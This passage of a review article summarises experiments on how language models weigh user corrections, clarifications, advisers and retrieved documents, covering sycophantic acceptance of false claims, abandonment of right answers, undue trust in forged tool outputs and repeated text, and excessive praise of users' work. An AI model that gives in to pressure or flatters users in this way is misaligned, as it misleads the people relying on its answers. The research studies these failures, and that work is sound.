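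The museum assistant would make the same kind of mistake if, after "I meant the maritime museum", it gave the maritime museum's hours but kept the city museum's ticket price. Nothing left over from the city museum should remain in the answer. Lin and colleagues call such leftovers contamination. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to score each answer for wording, content or structure that belonged to the abandoned meaning.

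Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash were tested on about 300 short writing, planning and coding tasks, plus a harder set of 30. Each task had three versions. One gave the model the full request, and the other two gave equivalent information in a different order, one with the clarified part first and the other with the ambiguous part first.

| Version | Gemini 2.5 Pro, successful | Gemini 2.5 Flash, successful |
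|---|---|---|
| Full request | 54.2% | 62.3% |
| Clarified part first | 50.0% | 55.4% |
| Ambiguous part first | 42.8% | 45.7% |

Putting the ambiguous part first lowered success by 7 points for Pro and 10 for Flash. Pro still met about 74% of the explicit constraints in every version, so it seems to have followed individual instructions about as often but failed the whole task more often.

This comparison does not prove that early commitment is the cause, because changing the order also changes which message comes last, and models may give extra weight to the most recent one. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this overlap with recency effects and report that contamination did not rise consistently for both models in this test.

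Contamination differed more clearly between types of task. When the ambiguous part came first, the average contamination score was 0.256 for coding, 0.141 for planning and 0.125 for writing. A wrong assumption about a program's data can shape its functions, checks and order of operations, whereas one about a memo's audience affects its tone, which a model can edit sentence by sentence. Success was also lowest in coding, at 24%, but the coding tasks may have been harder.

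Coding was also where a model's acknowledgement of a correction was least reliable. Models acknowledged the correction in 93.5% of coding tasks but revised their work in only 86.4%. In writing tasks, they revised their work more often (94.3%) than they acknowledged the correction (84.0%). Users therefore can't tell whether a model has revised its work from whether it says "You're right".

Giving the model a summary of the conversation instead of the full text raised success from 43% to 49% but also raised contamination from 0.177 to 0.228. In a separate check, 62.5% of summaries presented an open question as settled. For example, a summary might record that the user was asking about the city museum when the user had said only "the museum". Making the model keep an explicit record of the current task raised contamination further, to 0.295.

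Telling the model to discard its earlier assumptions and rebuild from the clarified request worked better. Success rose from 17.5% to 27.5%, and measured contamination fell from 0.100 to zero. Both success rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 trials per condition. That would mean 7 successes compared with 11, a difference that chance could explain. In another small test, having the model ask a question before answering kept it from committing to a wrong meaning but left some contamination. Having it ask first and then write the answer from scratch eliminated both problems.

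Lin and colleagues present these as small checks of their explanation, not as a general fix. Both models are from the Gemini 2.5 family, which newer models have surpassed, and one also served as the judge. But rebuilding the answer takes little work, and it makes sense whenever users clarify what they meant, since they are seldom wrong about that.

### Attachment to an earlier answer and overreaction to advice

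When someone disputes a fact, a model has to compare its confidence in its own answer with the reliability of the objection. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, measured the model's confidence and varied the stated reliability of the advice it received. They asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, and calculated the model's confidence from the probability it gave each option. They then told the model that another language model, which they had invented, had agreed or disagreed, and how accurate that adviser was, from 50% to 100%. In a third condition they concealed the adviser's answer. The model then answered again, either with its first answer visible or with "xx" in its place.

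The main results are for Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model:

| Adviser's answer | Changed its answer, first answer visible | Changed its answer, first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | 0% | about 12% |
| Same as the model's | 0% | almost 0% |
| Opposite | 39.2% | 85.0% |
| All three | 13.1% | 32.5% |

The 12% figure follows from the other averages and reflects ordinary randomness in the model's answers. Gemma was far less likely to change its first answer when it could see that answer. Its confidence in the answer also rose by about 21 points, although seeing it gave Gemma no new information.

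In an easier task, Gemma had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed 74.5% of the substituted answers, compared with 8.8% of its own, so it was not simply copying what it saw.

Gemma also gave opposing advice too much weight. Suppose a model is 75% sure of its answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy picks the other option. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the model is right fall from 3:1 to 9:7, so it should be 56% sure and keep its answer. With the first answer hidden, Gemma's confidence moved 2.58 times as far as it should have, on average. In this example, that would lower the model's confidence from 75% to about 27%, and it would switch answers. When the adviser agreed, Gemma's confidence moved 1.1 times as far as it should have.

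As with a user's reply to a clarifying question, a model choosing between two options should switch only if the adviser is more likely to be right than it is. Gemma switched much more readily:

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Switching makes sense below this confidence | Gemma usually switched below this confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

An adviser with 50% accuracy on two-option questions is no more accurate than chance, so its disagreement carries no information. Gemma still usually switched to the adviser's answer when its confidence in its own answer was below 77%.

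These thresholds come from trials where the first answer was hidden. In an ordinary chat it is visible, and the two biases shift the model's confidence in opposite directions. After opposing advice, Gemma's confidence in its first answer was on average 30 points too low when the answer was hidden and 9 points too high when it was visible. The model may weigh advice badly even when its average error is small, because two large errors can offset each other on average and still leave individual answers wrong.

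Rebuilding from a clean state, with the old answer removed, helps when the user has clarified what they meant. But if the user has made a factual claim, the old answer may be the main thing stopping the model from accepting it too easily. Gemma was more than twice as likely to follow opposing advice when it couldn't see its earlier answer. An assistant could start afresh when the user clarifies that they meant the maritime museum, but keep its earlier findings when the user says that the museum is closed on Mondays.

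GPT-4o showed both biases too. OpenAI's o1-preview also stuck to visible answers, but the researchers couldn't test how it weighed advice because they had no access to the probabilities they needed. In all these tests, the objection supposedly came from a model with a known accuracy, which real users don't have.

### Three ways to question an answer

Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, tested how models respond to the kind of challenge people actually write. They gave five models about 5,100 short mathematics problems and followed every answer with one of three questions: "Are you sure?", the same question with the model's answer included, or "Shouldn't it be 36?" They chose 36 because it was not the right answer to any problem. About half the problems had no answer, such as one about a girl who puts minus six crayons in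 each of 16 rows.

The researchers asked the same follow-up questions after right and wrong answers, so the questions didn't indicate whether an answer was right. A model might still check its work when challenged. The table shows the results for the problems that had answers. Each range covers the three follow-ups.

| Model | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.2–99.5% | about 5–10% |
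| Phi-4 | 97.0–99.7% | about 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0–98.3% | 11.8–23.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 70B) | 56.6–69.1% | 62–70% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.1–92.2% | up to 62.1% |

GPT-4o and Phi-4 rarely changed their answers, so they kept their right answers and most of their wrong ones. DeepSeek's model corrected about two thirds of its errors but also abandoned a third or more of its right answers. Claude came closest to both correcting its errors and keeping its right answers, but its correction rate is imprecise because it had made only about 50 errors.

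Whether reconsidering helps a model depends on how often it was right to begin with. DeepSeek's model was right 95% of the time at first. After "Are you sure?", it lost about 41 points of accuracy by abandoning right answers and gained about 3 by correcting wrong ones. A model that abandoned right answers and corrected wrong ones at the same rates would have become more accurate if it had started below about 60%. These rates imply a final accuracy of about 57% for DeepSeek's model, but the appendix reports an average of 37% over the three follow-ups, so the loss may have been larger.

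Mistral's response depended on the wording of the follow-up. It kept 92% of its right answers when the follow-up mentioned the model's answer, but only about 63% with either of the other two wordings. "Shouldn't it be 36?" also led it to replace 79% of its wrong answers with new wrong ones.

Most of the models were easier to mislead on problems with no answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the answer 36 on 1,127 of the 2,600 unanswerable problems (43%) when the user suggested it. On the answerable problems, it kept 98% of its right answers after the same suggestion. This fits the finding that models give in more easily when they are less confident, since the unanswerable problems had no right number for the model to keep. GPT-4o did not give 36 any more often when the user suggested it, but it abandoned 10% to 14% of its correct statements that a problem had no answer.

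The suggested answer, 36, would look absurd for many of the problems, so a more plausible number might have misled the models more often. The tests also covered only mathematics, and all five models now have stronger successors.

### How the two errors are linked

The pattern in the table also appears in newer models. Shapira and colleagues gave multiple-choice exam questions to two Claude models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and two versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna. They added a sentence endorsing an answer the model would otherwise reject, and varied the sentence's stated source. When the endorsed answer was wrong, it was the wrong option another model had found most plausible.

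All kinds of sources led models to change right answers to wrong ones. Models followed experts, textbooks and the results of a lookup tool far more often than a user who wrote "I believe the answer is B." They followed a source more often when the prompt gave a higher accuracy rate for it. When a user and a credible source endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer chose the source's answer more often than the user's. But models followed an unsupported claim more often when users presented it as their own view than when they attributed it to a friend or another person.

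Models were also easy to mislead about where a claim came from. When a user reported that a lookup tool had returned an answer, most models shifted toward that answer nearly as much as when the tool returned it directly. A user who misremembers or invents a search result can therefore influence these models almost as much as a real result would. Choosing between a user's claim and a retrieved passage is a separate problem, because the model can check what the passage says.

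To compare the two kinds of error, Shapira and colleagues added questions that the model had initially answered wrongly. For these, the user or source endorsed the right answer, so half of all endorsed answers were now right.

| Model | Adopted the user's answer | Adopted a credible source's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

A model that accepted every right answer and no wrong ones would score 50% in either column. Opus 5 scored 27% with a credible source, so it accepted at most 54% of that source's right answers and ignored at least 46%. Sonnet 5 scored 78% with the user, so it accepted at least 56% of the user's wrong answers. A test that used only wrong claims would not reveal the right corrections that Opus 5 ignored.

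This difference could arise because more confident models are harder to persuade, whoever is speaking. Shapira and colleagues therefore also changed one model at a time, using instructions meant to make it defer less to the user. The instructions mentioned only the user, but models also became less willing to follow credible sources. The drop in deference to users and the drop in deference to credible sources had a correlation of 0.87 among the four newer models, and 0.90 among two small open-weight models, whose internal activity the researchers also adjusted directly.

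Some of these instructions also made models less accurate when no user was disputing their answers. An instruction to reflect cut the rate at which the small model Llama 3.1 8B gave in to users from 57% to 22%, but it also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, from 57% to 36%.

Most of these experiments put the claim in the first message, before the model had answered, so they did not strictly test correction. The researchers repeated them with a follow-up that began "Are you sure?" and stated the user's belief. The same patterns held, but whether a model went along with the user on a particular question correlated only moderately between the two versions (0.49).

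### Removing the weights behind sycophancy

A correlation between two behaviours doesn't show that they have a common cause inside the model. To test for one, Shapira and colleagues removed weights, the numbers a model learns in training, from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They collected 512 cases in which each model had given in to a user and estimated how much each weight contributed to those responses. They then set 1,000 weights to zero, about one in ten million, sparing those that mattered for ordinary questions and instructions.

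The models became less sycophantic even under kinds of pressure that weren't used to choose the weights. When a user objected to a right answer, Llama gave it up 49% of the time, down from 85%, and Qwen 15%, down from 38%. Performance on other tasks stayed close to its original level. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size instead made almost no difference to sycophancy.

The models also became less responsive to good corrections. The researchers measured responsiveness as the average shift in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. By Bayes' rule, the shift is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio the model in effect applied.

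| Claim | Llama 3.1 8B, before → after | Qwen2.5 7B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, from the user | 5.59 → 3.63 | 16.37 → 9.42 |
| Right, from the user | 5.91 → 2.95 | 19.06 → 13.29 |
| Wrong, from a reliable source | 6.49 → 3.88 | 24.97 → 15.91 |
| Right, from a reliable source | 6.14 → 2.86 | 24.86 → 18.72 |

In Llama, the influence of the user's wrong claims fell by 35%, while that of right claims from a reliable source fell by 53%. In Qwen, the falls were 42% and 25%. Both models therefore showed the trade-off, but it was less severe in Qwen, so it may be possible to reduce one error by more than the other.

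The size of the shifts shows how far both models were from weighting sources sensibly. A shift of 5.59 means that Llama treated a bare "I believe the answer is B" as if users were about 270 times as likely to say it when B was right as when it was wrong. A source that is right nine times in ten on four-option questions, and picks each wrong option equally often, warrants a ratio of only about 27. Llama's shifts for reliable sources correspond to ratios of roughly 460 to 660. Some sources in the test, such as several independent references that agreed, warranted more than 27, but Llama was probably giving too much weight to many of the reliable sources. So some of the responsiveness it lost may have been excessive.

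The researchers then chose 1,000 weights again, this time using only cases in which models had followed reliable sources. About a third of these weights had also been chosen the first time, compared with 70% to 85% when the researchers repeated the original selection with different examples. The two behaviours therefore depend on only some of the same weights. The evidence comes from two small models, because the method needs access to a model's weights.

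### Agreement as a way of winning approval

The usual explanation for sycophancy is training. Developers train models on people's ratings of their answers or on the scores of reward models. Both tend to favour responses that agree with the user, so training can reward agreement even when the user is wrong. On this account, models learn to produce answers that score well, including ones that accept false corrections.

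Shapira and colleagues told models either that the user would see the answer and could respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. The user's wrong claim had about the same effect in both cases. If the models were agreeing in order to please, they should have agreed less when the user would never see the answer.

A model that ignored these instructions would give the same result, so the researchers checked that the models had understood them. They asked the models who would see the answer, and added a points game in which one choice was worth making only if the answer reached the user. The models could use the information when it affected their score.

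This is good evidence against the idea that a model gives in because it predicts how this particular user will react. The influence of textbooks and experts is also evidence against it, since agreeing with a textbook that contradicts the user doesn't please the user.

The results do not rule out training on human approval as a cause. Such training could have taught models to accept whatever a prompt asserts, and that habit would persist even with no user to please. The prompts in both conditions also said that only factual correctness counted, which may have weakened any tendency to please before the comparison began. Models also gave more weight to the user's own view than to a friend's, which a tendency to seek approval would easily explain. A more direct test would compare the same model before and after training on human ratings, using the same claims from users and other sources. Training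 can change how readily a model agrees, as it did in the overly agreeable GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

The approval account may also better explain other kinds of sycophancy. Removing the 1,000 weights did not consistently reduce excessive praise for users' poems and arguments, or excessive validation of their moral views. When a model flatters a poem, the user has made no factual claim that the model could give too much weight.

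If models gave in only to please users, penalising agreement with false claims should make them more accurate with few side effects. If they give in because they put too much weight on any claim in a prompt, the same penalty could also teach them to ignore right corrections. To avoid that, training would have to include both right and wrong corrections, and reward the model for distinguishing evidence from pressure.

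## When the user and the retrieved documents disagree

The museum assistant has retrieved a page listing Monday hours for the maritime museum, but the user says the museum is closed on Mondays. The model's parametric knowledge is unlikely to show which is right, since few models have learned a particular museum's opening hours. Several studies have measured which source models follow when nobody has told them which one to trust.

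### An experiment with three sources

In the experiment mentioned in the first section, Li and colleagues set a model's own knowledge against claims from a user and a document. They tested 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on multiple-choice questions about common sense and school mathematics. One question was where a revolving door also serves as a security measure, and the right answer was a bank. The user's claim might read "The answer is bank, I assume", and the document's "The answer is bank, documents say". A wrong claim gave the model's own wrong answer or, if the model had answered correctly, the wrong option it found most plausible.

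Every question appeared in 13 versions:

| Claims in the prompt | Versions |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| User only, right or wrong | 2 |
| Document only, right or wrong | 2 |
| Both, each right or wrong, in either order | 8 |

The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how much each of several factors changes the odds of an outcome. Here the outcome is a right answer:

log(odds of a right answer) = b₀ + b₁P + b₂U + b₃(U × Uright) + b₄D + b₅(D × Dright)

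P is 1 if the model was right without help and 0 if it was wrong. U and D are 1 if the user or the document makes a claim, and Uright and Dright are 1 if that claim is right. A right claim from the user therefore adds b₂ + b₃ to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by e^(b₂ + b₃). A right claim from a document multiplies the odds by e^(b₄ + b₅). The user-to-document reliance ratio is the user's factor divided by the document's. If it is below 1, a right claim helps the model more when it comes from a document.

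Here is the result for GPT-4o-mini on the common-sense questions:

| Model right without help | Right claim from user | Right claim from document | Reliance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33.82 | 12.13 | 18.36 | 0.66 |

The odds of a right answer were about 34 times as high on questions the model could already answer. A correct claim from the user multiplied the odds by 12.13 and one from a document by 18.36, so the user's multiplier was about two-thirds of the document's. The difference is smaller in terms of probability. If the model had a 20% chance of being right, a correct claim from the user would raise it to 75% and one from a document to 82%.

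Documents had more influence than users in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and question set. The ratio of user influence to document influence averaged 0.90, a mild preference for documents, but ranged from 0.43 for a small Qwen3 model to 1.55 for the base version of Llama 3.1 70B. Post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, shifted influence toward documents. The average ratio fell from 1.19 to 0.85 in the Llama models and from 0.95 to 0.84 in the Qwen3 models.

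The preference almost disappeared when the claims sounded more natural. In a second set of prompts, the claim from the user or document was a full statement about revolving doors and banks, followed by "from what I recall" or "according to recent findings". Compared with the bare claims, the average ratio rose from 0.85 to 0.97 on common sense and from 0.84 to 0.99 on mathematics.

### Accepting right claims and resisting wrong ones

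The reliance ratio counts only right claims, so it doesn't measure how easily each source misleads a model. Li and colleagues measured that separately, using prompts with a single claim. Models that had been wrong adopted a right claim 78% to 90% of the time on average, depending on the source and question set, but those that had been right kept their answer against a wrong claim only 31% to 41% of the time.

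In one comparison, models accepted 90% of right claims attributed to documents and 87% of those attributed to users. When the claim was wrong and the model's own answer was right, models kept their answer 31% of the time if the claim was attributed to a document and 41% if it was attributed to a user. When the user and the document contradicted each other, the two claims largely cancelled out and the model's confidence in the right answer barely changed.

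When Li and colleagues told Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode to rely only on its own knowledge, it kept 57% of its correct answers when given wrong claims, up from 45% without the instruction, and it accepted correct claims just as often. The instruction suits questions the model can answer by itself, but it wouldn't help with facts the model has to look up, such as a museum's opening hours.

The researchers also fine-tuned two small models on all 13 versions of the training questions, and compared this with fine-tuning on questions without claims. These are the accuracy figures for Qwen3-8B without its reasoning mode:

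| Fine-tuning | No claims | Right claims | Wrong claims | User and document disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1% | 96.7% | 10.7% | 59.9% |
| Questions without claims | 76.1% | 96.7% | 21.4% | 66.5% |
| All 13 versions | 74.6% | 89.6% | 51.7% | 73.7% |

After training on all 13 versions, the model kept 67% of its right answers when faced with wrong claims, up from 18%. But when it had been wrong, it accepted only 65% of right claims, down from 92%. Llama 3 8B changed in the same way. This is the trade-off described in the previous section, though it is more favorable here than for most of the methods there. Compared with training on plain questions, the mixed training lowered accuracy by 7 points when claims were right and raised it by 30 when they were wrong, so it improves overall accuracy if more than about one claim in five is wrong.

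The 13 versions contain equal numbers of right and wrong claims. A model trained on them equally often would learn to doubt sources as if they were wrong half the time, so it would probably be too sceptical of a good reference work.

All 27 models are now old. The "documents" in this experiment were single sentences with no author, date or argument, so a model had no way to judge their quality. The results show how much the word "documents" influences models, but they are weaker evidence of how models treat a real page.

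### Real passages that contain the answer

Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, used real passages. They took 830 difficult research questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, and first had four open-weight models answer without any documents. When a model answered wrongly, they put its answer into a later conversation about the same question. The answer appeared either as the assistant's own earlier statement or in a message where the user wrote "I'm certain the answer is" followed by the wrong answer, and then "Please confirm it."

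The researchers combined these claims with four levels of evidence: no passages, passages on the topic that lacked the answer, passages from relevant documents that also lacked it, and up to 3,000 words of passages that contained it. This produced 26,665 test conditions on 709 questions. The table shows the results when the passages contained the answer. The first two columns give the change in accuracy compared with providing the same passages without a wrong claim.

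| Model | Assistant had stated the wrong answer confidently | User insisted on the wrong answer | Definite answers that repeated the user's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | −1.1 points | −2.4 points | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 0.0 points | −3.5 points | 1.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | −2.0 points | −12.6 points | 5.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | −16.1 points | −32.9 points | 49.5% |

Two of the models hardly reacted to the user. Nemotron's accuracy fell from 73.2% to 40.3%, mostly because it adopted the user's answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss answered 468 questions correctly when the user made no claim, but failed to answer 67 of those correctly when the user insisted. It declined to answer 34 of the 67, which leaves the user better off than false confirmation would. It adopted the user's claim in only 19, gave a different wrong answer in 12, and gave no single answer in two.

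These losses can't all be attributed to the user's authority. The insisting condition changed who was speaking, how strongly the claim was worded, and the model's task, since the user also asked it to confirm something. Under the scoring rules, the reply "I can't confirm that" counts as an abstention, although it may be a reasonable response to the request. In a smaller test with search tools, the researchers gave the user and the assistant the same hedged sentence. Averaged over two models, the speaker made no difference to how often the agent adopted the wrong answer (margin of error ±6 points). Qwen3.5 adopted it 7 points more often from the user, and Nemotron 7 points less often.

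The contents of the passages mattered much more than the user's insistence. Even when the user insisted, the four models together were 75.1 points more accurate with passages that contained the answer than with passages that were merely on topic. The gain was 87.3 points when the wrong answer came from the assistant as a hedged guess. These gains are so large partly because the study used only questions that the model had got wrong without documents, so the model was unlikely to answer correctly unless the passages supplied the answer.

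When the passages lacked the answer, the user's claim usually filled the gap:

| Passages supplied | Definite answers that repeated the insisting user's wrong claim |
|---|---|
| None | 88.2% |
| On topic, without the answer | 83.2% |
| From relevant documents, without the answer | 57.7% |
| Containing the answer | 16.2% |

Passages that were only on topic therefore gave little protection when a model did answer. With these passages, some models answered less often when the user insisted. The abstention rate rose by 41 points in gpt-oss and 21 points in Qwen3.5, while Nemotron almost never abstained.

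The user's wrong claim in this study was always a mistake the model had made earlier, so it matched the model's parametric knowledge. A user who made an unrelated mistake might have had less influence.

### When the assistant has to find the document first

In an ordinary search, a model can weigh a page against what the user says only after finding and opening it. Pagadala and colleagues tested this by giving Qwen3.5 and Nemotron search tools. Even when the researchers put a page containing the answer at the top of the first results, the models opened a decisive source in only 36% to 46% of runs.

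Putting the decisive passage directly into the prompt worked better. Compared with an uninformative passage, it raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points for Nemotron. Even with the decisive passage in its prompt, Nemotron searched until it reached its limit in 19 of 51 runs and gave no answer. These tests covered only about 25 questions per model, but they show that an assistant can respond to a correction by searching again without fixing its answer.

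A correct suggestion can help an agent search. On a separate set of 100 questions, suggesting the correct answer in the conversation raised Qwen3.5's accuracy from 29% to 46% and Nemotron's from 13% to 34%. Both agents also found the page with the answer more often. A user's correction could help in the same way. "It's closed on Mondays" gives the museum assistant something specific to look for, such as a notice of new winter hours, even if it doesn't accept the correction.

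### How labels change the weight of a claim

A user can state a value as a belief or as the result of a calculation, and a tool can return the same value directly. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) compares these cases using arithmetic problems. For example, a model has to work out 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, after receiving the suggestion 137. The study covers twelve open models and more than ten million trials, and nine of the models took the main arithmetic tests.

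All nine models adopted wrong answers more often from a tool than from a user. Attributing a wrong answer to the user instead of a tool cut the odds that the model adopted it by a factor of about 3 in Qwen3-4B and more than 100 in Llama 3.1 70B. The type of tool (calculator, Python or generic maths function) made little difference.

All nine models also accepted the user's answer more often when the user wrote "My calculator showed" than when the user wrote "I believe the answer is", with a median difference of about 18 percentage points. In eight of the nine, the rate for a hedged report fell between the two.

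Nothing in the conversation proves that the user has a calculator or typed the problem correctly. A misreported result still gets the extra weight, as Shapira and colleagues also found when users reported lookups. Tool messages have the same weakness if someone else can write into that part of the prompt. Kawada and Kellis conclude that a model cannot establish a message's origin by reading it. Software outside the model has to check the origin, for example by verifying a cryptographic tag that only the real tool can produce.

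The tool label also changes how much models rely on what they already know. The models in this study behaved approximately as if they used a modified version of Bayes' rule:

odds after the claim = strength of the claim × (odds before the claim)^w

A Bayesian would give prior knowledge full weight (w = 1). The nine models had values between 0.20 and 0.65, so they all discounted their own prior knowledge. In every model, w was lower when the claim came from a tool than when it came from a user. For Llama 3.3 70B, it was 0.85 with a user and 0.44 with a tool. Suppose this model initially favours the right answer over the suggested one by 100 to 1. Before the claim itself is counted as evidence, the discount reduces those odds to about 50 to 1 with a user and about 8 to 1 with a tool. For the small Gemma 4 E4B, w was zero with a tool, so its earlier preference between the two answers had no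 effect.

A reliable calculator's output should have a high likelihood ratio, which can easily outweigh a model's guess. But the model's prior knowledge should still count, because it would let the model detect an absurd result.

Kawada and Kellis also found that a model was most easily persuaded by wrong answers it already tended to give. Gemma 4 31B adopted 65% of suggestions that matched its own most common mistake on a problem, compared with 6% of similar wrong values. This suggests that the wrong claims in the search-agent study were unusually persuasive.

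Models do not always give tools more weight than users. Llama 3.3 70B followed tools more readily than users in arithmetic, but less readily when writing out the complementary strand of a DNA sequence. How the models weighed evidence depended more on the combination of model and task than on either alone, and model size did not predict it.

### Governments, newspapers and strangers

Retrieved documents also contradict one another, and the sources they are attributed to affect how models answer. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings and products. The tables differed in one detail, such as a person's date of birth. Because everything was invented, the models had no relevant knowledge and neither version was more plausible. The researchers measured how the probability of each answer changed when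 they added sources to the tables.

Models gave the most weight to government agencies, then newspapers, then named individuals and social media accounts. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. The individuals were sources quoted in the prompt, so we can't infer from the ranking where the models would place the user.

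Repetition reversed this ranking. When the researchers showed the social media version twice, both times from the same account, all 13 models preferred it to the government's version. The repeat shifted their preference by 30 points on average. Two tables from two different accounts shifted it by 34 points, but a single table naming both accounts shifted it by only 6. The models were therefore responding mainly to seeing the text twice, and hardly at all to the number of sources.

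Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning Gemma 3 4B and adding a prompt about credibility worked better, cutting the effect of repetition from 33 points to 7. But in Kawada and Kellis's arithmetic tests, models largely discounted an exact repeat of a tool's message, so the effect may depend on the task or the format.

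Repetition is a practical problem for an assistant that searches the web. Ten travel sites may have copied the same outdated hours for a maritime museum, while a user who went there last Monday corrects them only once.

### Whether more evidence protects against pressure

If a short document doesn't stop a model from giving in to an insistent user, a fuller one might. Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, using 770 claims from two US National Climate Assessments. The experts who wrote these reports rated their confidence in each claim as very high, high, medium or low. Nineteen models with up to 32 billion parameters had to choose the experts' rating.

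The researchers first showed models the claim alone, then added a description of the evidence, a list of research gaps, and finally the experts' explanation of their confidence. The user either said nothing about the rating or pushed for one at the opposite end of the scale by stating a belief, expressing doubt or citing other researchers.

Without pressure, more evidence generally made models more accurate. Under pressure, it depended on the model. The table shows accuracy when the user said that several researchers disagreed with the right rating:

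| Model | Claim only | With evidence | With research gaps too | With the explanation of confidence too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4.3% | 38.1% | 35.8% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.4% | 26.6% | 29.2% | 56.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.9% | 16.6% | 11.7% | 47.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.3% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 49.6% |

Evidence protected Mistral and Qwen2.5, whose accuracy had fallen from over 50% to single digits when they had only the claim. Gemma and Llama became easier to sway as they received more evidence, until the last stage. Koneru and colleagues suggest that a list of uncertainties leaves a model more room to reinterpret the evidence in the user's favour. The user usually argued that the evidence was limited, and a list of research gaps seems to support this.

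The improvement at the last stage is less impressive than it looks, because the experts' explanation uses the same terms as the ratings and a model could often copy the right rating from it. Even so, these four models scored only 47% to 59%, while always answering "high" would have scored 53.9%. The best result the researchers mention for this condition is 66.5%, from Qwen2.5 32B.

That baseline also explains why Gemma 3 270M, the smallest model, appeared robust to pressure. It scored 54.2% on the bare claims both with and without pressure, which is almost exactly what it would get by nearly always answering "high". The evidence may therefore have had as little effect on its answers as the pressure did.

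Models also differed in the kind of pressure that affected them. Llama 3.1 8B lost only a few points when the user cited other researchers, but its accuracy on the bare claims fell from 31.8% to 14.7% when the user merely expressed doubt. All the pressure messages ended with "Please rate it accordingly", so some models may have been following an instruction rather than revising their view of the evidence. Even so, a long, relevant document clearly does not guarantee that a model will keep relying on it when the user disagrees.

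### Why following documents is not good judgement

A model can follow documents for poor reasons, such as repetition. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, gave four models web documents that opposed their initial answers to controversial yes-or-no questions. The models changed their answers in 63% to 68% of cases when given up to ten different documents, and in 70% to 77% when given up to ten reworded copies of a single document, even though the copies added no evidence. The effect of repetition weakened when the prompt already included one document from each side, so showing a model the opposing case may make it less easily swayed by it.

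Models can also adopt answers that they are able to recognise as wrong. Kawada and Kellis gave models logic puzzles in which a set of true-or-false values must satisfy a list of conditions. Checking a proposed solution is much easier than finding one. Qwen3-32B rejected every invalid solution when asked only to check it, but adopted every one when asked to solve the puzzle with the same invalid solutions in the prompt. All twelve models adopted at least 93% of the invalid solutions. In later tests on scientific problems, most models wrote almost no working before they answered. Gemma 4 31B was the exception, and it adopted fewer wrong suggestions the longer it worked. Asking a model to check a claim may therefore achieve little unless the system also makes the model's answer depend on the result.

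Some methods make models favour the supplied text. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) reports a test of one, AdaCAD, on questions that the model could answer correctly without help. Given a passage with a wrong answer, AdaCAD produced a wrong answer 70% of the time, compared with 20% for a model that read the passage without AdaCAD. Some benchmarks would reward this behaviour. One described in *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) uses deliberately false documents and counts a model as correct when it follows them, even if the user disagrees. This tests whether a model can follow a document despite pressure, but a model that followed every document would get full marks.

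A designer can expect a typical post-trained model to favor documents slightly, and more strongly when a claim carries an official name or looks like a tool's output. Most current models will probably use a passage that plainly contains the answer. But the exceptions are large, and these averages don't predict how a particular assistant will behave on a particular task. The designer has to test the assistant on the kinds of questions and documents it will handle, including cases where the document is wrong and the user is right.

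The results for those cases need to stay separate from the rest. Suppose that one of the two sources is always right, that it is the document in 75% of disagreements, and that the assistant always follows one or the other. Here are two invented assistants:

| | Follows a right document | Follows a wrong document | Follows the document overall | Answers correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First assistant | 80% | 80% | 80% | 65% |
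| Second assistant | 95% | 35% | 80% | 87.5% |

Both models follow the documents at the same rate, so a test of source preference could not distinguish them. The first would be more accurate if it always followed the document, because it would then be right 75% of the time. The second is more accurate than any fixed preference would make it, because it uses signs of whether a document is reliable, such as its date, its author or the fact that the user has just visited the place in question.

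## How much weight a user's claim should get

To do better than always preferring one source, an assistant has to weigh both sides of each disagreement. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and the assistant starts with no reason to prefer either. It then retrieves a passage that supports A, which it is nine times as likely to find if A is true as if B is. The odds of A are now 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. If the user then says that the answer is B, Bayes' rule tells us to divide the odds of A by the likelihood ratio of the user's statement, which is how many times as likely the user is to say B if B is true as if A is.

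| What the user's statement rests on | Likelihood ratio | Odds of A to B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge of a public fact | 4 | 9 to 4 | 69% |
| Knowledge of the user's own affairs | 49 | 9 to 49 | 16% |
| Something the assistant said earlier | 1 | 9 to 1 | 90% |

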